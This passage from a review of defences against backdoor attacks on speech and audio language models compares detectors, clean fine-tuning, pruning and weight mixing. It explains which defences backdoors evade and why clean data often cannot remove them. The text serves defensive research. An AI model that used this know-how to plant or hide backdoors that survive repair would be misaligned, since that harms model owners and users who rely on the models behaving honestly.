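| Room echo | 30.19% | 7.53% |
| Average | 13.54% | 4.54% |

Both detectors caught added sounds almost perfectly, but STEP was much better at catching the other triggers. The mixing test alone had error rates of 45.30% on emotional tone and 43.91% on room echo, close to guessing. The mild-disturbance test alone had error rates of 6.60% and 6.56%, slightly lower than when the two tests were combined.

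Wang and colleagues tested three other detectors. Two did no better than guessing, and the third, TeCo, usually ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. One of the first two, SCALE-UP, checks whether a model's answer stays the same as the recording is made louder, but many speech models first adjust every recording to a standard volume, which cancels the change.

STEP's error rate varied by network. In speaker identification, it was 3.59% for ECAPA-TDNN. In keyword recognition, it was 4.4% for an x-vector network, 10.6% for a convolutional network and 11.7% for a recurrent network. The convolutional and recurrent rates are close, so the weakness of Xin and Lv's detector on their LSTM may not extend to recurrent networks in general.

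The cost in clean accuracy follows directly. If a model is right on 98.9% of ordinary recordings and the detector refuses 4.54% of them, regardless of whether the model would have been right, then

$$98.9\% \times (1 - 0.0454) \approx 94.4\%$$

of users get a correct answer. This is a loss of 4.5 points, more than most of the attacks on speaker identification caused. The assumption about refusals hardly matters here. If the detector happened to refuse every recording that the model would have got wrong, the result would be 95.5%, and if it refused only recordings that the model would have got right, 94.4%.

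The average also understates the loss of clean accuracy for the harder triggers. The four that change the voice or the room have a mean error rate of 7.7%, and refusing that share of clean recordings would lower accuracy to about 91.3%.

An owner can't choose the equal-error threshold in practice, because finding it requires triggered recordings. Wang and colleagues suggest using only clean recordings to set the threshold at a chosen false-alarm rate. The share of triggered recordings missed would then depend on the attack.

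False alarms also outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose one recording in 1,000 has a trigger, and the detector misses 4.54% of triggered recordings and wrongly flags 4.54% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 recordings, it would flag about 95 of the 100 triggered ones and about 4,540 of the clean ones, so about one alarm in 50 would be real. The detector also needs 26 extra queries to the model for each recording, although the owner can run them together.

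Detection reduced clean accuracy less in a speaker verification test. STEP had an error rate of 1.2% against the attack that uses one trigger for each group of speakers, on a d-vector network trained on TIMIT. In the original study of that attack, the same kind of network had an equal error rate of 5.3% after poisoning. Adding STEP to such a system would raise its rejection rate for genuine users from 5.3% to about 6.4%.

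Wang and colleagues also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on three phones. Of the 180 recordings tried, STEP detected every one on which the attack had worked, but the paper doesn't report the false alarm rate on ordinary speech recorded in the same way. All the main experiments used a poisoning rate of 20%, and a backdoor learned from less poison might respond differently to the two tests.

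An owner can also check the model instead of its inputs. For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse works out what change to the inputs would make the model always give that answer. If one answer needs an unusually small change, it may be a backdoor's target. The method does not affect clean accuracy, but it missed the backdoor that Xiong and colleagues planted. The target speaker's anomaly score was 1.71, below the usual threshold of 2. Several non-target speakers scored about as high or higher, so lowering the threshold would have flagged them too.

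### Fine-tuning on clean data

Repair is attractive because it doesn't have to be repeated for every recording. The simplest method is to try to remove the backdoor by training the model further on clean data. *You Are the Trigger* reports that this worked on Whisper-medium but often failed on the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. The table gives attack success for two target speakers.

| Model and target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb, target left out | After VoxCeleb, target included |
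|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Xiong and colleagues had almost no success with the same approach when they fine-tuned a backdoored ECAPA-TDNN model for 50 epochs on 5% of the clean training recordings. On LibriSpeech, clean accuracy stayed nearly constant and attack success fell only slightly. On VoxCeleb1, clean accuracy gradually rose, but the backdoor still worked about as well as before.

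The two experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the result. Whisper had learned to transcribe from a huge amount of speech before it was backdoored, so fine-tuning could restore its earlier behaviour. Xiong and colleagues trained ECAPA-TDNN on poisoned data from the start, so it had no earlier clean state to restore. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Omni also had extensive clean training and kept much of its backdoor.

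Xiong and colleagues also used different repair data, reusing recordings from the training collection. On LibriSpeech the model already identified about 99% of speakers correctly, so the penalty was probably small and would have changed the weights little. On VoxCeleb1, however, clean accuracy improved, so the weights did change, yet the backdoor survived.

The trigger may matter most. Ordinary recordings almost never contain the timing pattern that Xiong and colleagues used, so clean data include nothing that contradicts the backdoor. For a linear model, the effect is exact. Let *w* be the weights, *u* the direction of the trigger and *xᵢ* the clean recordings. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights by a sum of clean recordings, each multiplied by a number *eᵢ* that depends on the model's error. If no clean recording has any component along *u*, then

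$$u\cdot\Delta w = -\eta\sum_i e_i\,(u\cdot x_i) = 0$$

where η is the step size. Fine-tuning then leaves the backdoor exactly as it was. This is the same condition under which Peinemann and colleagues proved that a backdoor has no effect on clean answers. In a linear model, at least, a backdoor that costs no clean accuracy is also one that clean data can't remove. Real networks reuse the same weights for many purposes, so fine-tuning can disturb a backdoor indirectly.

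A person's voice is a different kind of trigger because it has much in common with other voices, so correct transcripts of other speakers may weaken the rule. Correct transcripts of the target directly contradict it, which fits the last column of the table, where including the target's own speech removed the backdoor from both models. To remove it this way, an owner would need to know who the target was or happen to have that person's speech.

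Comparing Whisper with Qwen is fairer than comparing either with ECAPA-TDNN, because the speakers and repair collections were the same. The comparison shows that the model matters, but two speakers are too few to say how much. Attack success before repair was also well below the more than 94% that Xiong and colleagues reached.

*You Are the Trigger* doesn't report word error rates after repair, though fine-tuning may itself harm the model. An owner who repaired Whisper on English speech and then tested it only on English could miss the kind of damage to other languages that Zolkepli found.

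### Removing or replacing weights

Pruning removes neurons that respond weakly to clean recordings, on the theory that a backdoor uses neurons that ordinary speech barely activates. Fine-pruning, the usual form, then fine-tunes the model on clean data to recover any lost accuracy.

Schoof and colleagues pruned speaker identification models whose trigger was emotional tone, but left out the fine-tuning for lack of time. In early tests, pruning only the last convolutional layer had little effect on some of the attacks, so they varied how many layers they pruned as well as how many neurons. At best, pruning lowered attack success by 40% without affecting clean accuracy. A strong attack would still succeed more than half the time. They also tried a version of STRIP and three ways of altering the audio, but singled out pruning as the promising defence.

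Xiong and colleagues also pruned ECAPA-TDNN, with worse results. Light pruning barely changed clean accuracy or attack success, and heavier pruning lowered both. The number of speakers might explain part of the difference. Two of Schoof and colleagues' three datasets have ten speakers, while each of Xiong and colleagues' datasets has 251, and a network of similar size probably has more unneeded neurons when it has fewer speakers to distinguish. This explanation is a guess, because the triggers also differed.

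Fine-Mixing, another repair, combines the weights of a backdoored model with those of a clean one. It requires a clean model of the same design, which an owner may have if the attack happened during fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues applied it to their three audio language models. Each cell shows the share of untriggered harmful requests refused after mixing, followed by attack success after mixing.

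| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% / 65.0% | 13.2% / 23.0% | 91.7% / 94.2% |
| Emotion | 100% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 4.8% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Background noise | 100% / 0.0% | 1.7% / 0.0% | 92.6% / 92.8% |
| Accent | 100% / 9.6% | 1.1% / 12.2% | 100% / 79.6% |

On Qwen2-Audio, mixing removed two backdoors completely without reducing refusals. On Qwen2.5-Omni, attack success also fell, but only because the model stopped working: it invented things and gave irrelevant replies, so it neither refused harmful requests nor answered them. Attack success alone would make this look like a good repair. On MiniCPM-o, mixing removed the emotion backdoor but left the noise backdoor slightly stronger, with attack success rising from 86.0% to 92.8%.

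Owners who control training can act before the model learns the backdoor. Li Xinyuan and colleagues tried two such defences against their clean-label attack on spoken commands. One used a classifier to find and discard altered recordings, and the other passed all the training data through a network that removes adversarial noise. They report mixed success. They had built neither defence for this set of commands, and they suggest that training the defences on it might help. The classifier had been 98% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. If it wrongly discarded 2% of clean recordings, the speech model would probably lose little clean accuracy, provided that the discarded recordings weren't all of the same word.

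### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparisons are between models that one team attacked and defended in the same way. In such comparisons, a low-pass filter did far less harm to RawNet3 than to the other two speaker models, detection worked better on Xin and Lv's convolutional network than on their LSTM, and clean fine-tuning removed a backdoor more easily from Whisper than from Qwen2.5-Omni.

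Ranking the defences across papers is much less reliable, because the papers use different attacks and define accuracy differently. Lin and colleagues, for example, measure it by counting refusals of harmful requests, so a model could get the highest score by refusing everything.

Results also tend to favour the people who report them. Wang and colleagues and Xin and Lv proposed the detectors that did well in their tests, while Xiong and colleagues had reason to hope that defences would fail against their attack. The successful repairs in *You Are the Trigger* and the pruning results from Schoof and colleagues are more convincing because both teams were reporting a weakness in their own attacks. Most of the tests also assume that the attacker hasn't prepared for the defence. Wang and colleagues argue that it would be hard for a trigger to pass both of STEP's tests, but leave the experiment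 to future work.

In the table below, accuracy means clean accuracy unless otherwise noted. The rows for refused inputs are calculated from published error rates, assuming the detector's mistakes are independent of the model's. The STEP row uses the 98.9% accuracy from the example above.

| Defence | Model and trigger | Accuracy before → after | Attack success before → after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
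| Low-pass filter | ECAPA-TDNN, all-pass filter | 98.9% → 13.6% | 99.7% → 98.9% | Xiong and colleagues |
| Low-pass filter | RawNet3, all-pass filter | 99.3% → 94.1% | 94.9% → 98.2% | Xiong and colleagues |
| Removing non-speech | Whisper Tiny, car horn after speech | Word error rate 1% → 4% to 9.5% | about 90% → about 60% | Bartolini and colleagues |
| Removing non-speech | Qwen2.5-Omni, noise | Refusals 100% → 100% | 98.0% → 0.0% | Lin and colleagues |
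| McAdams anonymisation | Whisper-medium, Patel's voice | Not reported | about 55% → 7.3% | *You Are the Trigger* |
| Refusing 5% of clean inputs | Convolutional keyword network, environmental noise | 92.1% → 87.5% | 99.9% → 0.7% | Xin and Lv |
| Refusing 5% of clean inputs | LSTM keyword network, environmental noise | 92.9% → 88.2% | 99.5% → 6.5% | Xin and Lv |
| Cleaning every input | Convolutional keyword network, environmental noise | 97.0% → 86.4% | 98.8% → 4.1% | Xin and Lv |
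| STEP, refusing 4.54% | x-vector, average of seven triggers | 98.9% → 94.4% | 98.6% → 4.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Clean fine-tuning | ECAPA-TDNN, all-pass filter | Almost unchanged on LibriSpeech | Slightly lower | Xiong and colleagues |
| Clean fine-tuning on VoxPopuli | Whisper-medium, Watts's voice | Not reported | 66.4% → 0.0% | *You Are the Trigger* |
| Clean fine-tuning on VoxPopuli | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts's voice | Not reported | 50.9% → 45.7% | *You Are the Trigger* |
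| Pruning | Speaker identification, emotional tone | Unchanged in the best case | Lower by up to 40% | Schoof and colleagues |
| Mixing in clean weights | Qwen2-Audio, emotion | Refusals 97.9% → 100% | 100% → 0.0% | Lin and colleagues |
| Mixing in clean weights | Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | Refusals 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 4.8% | Lin and colleagues |
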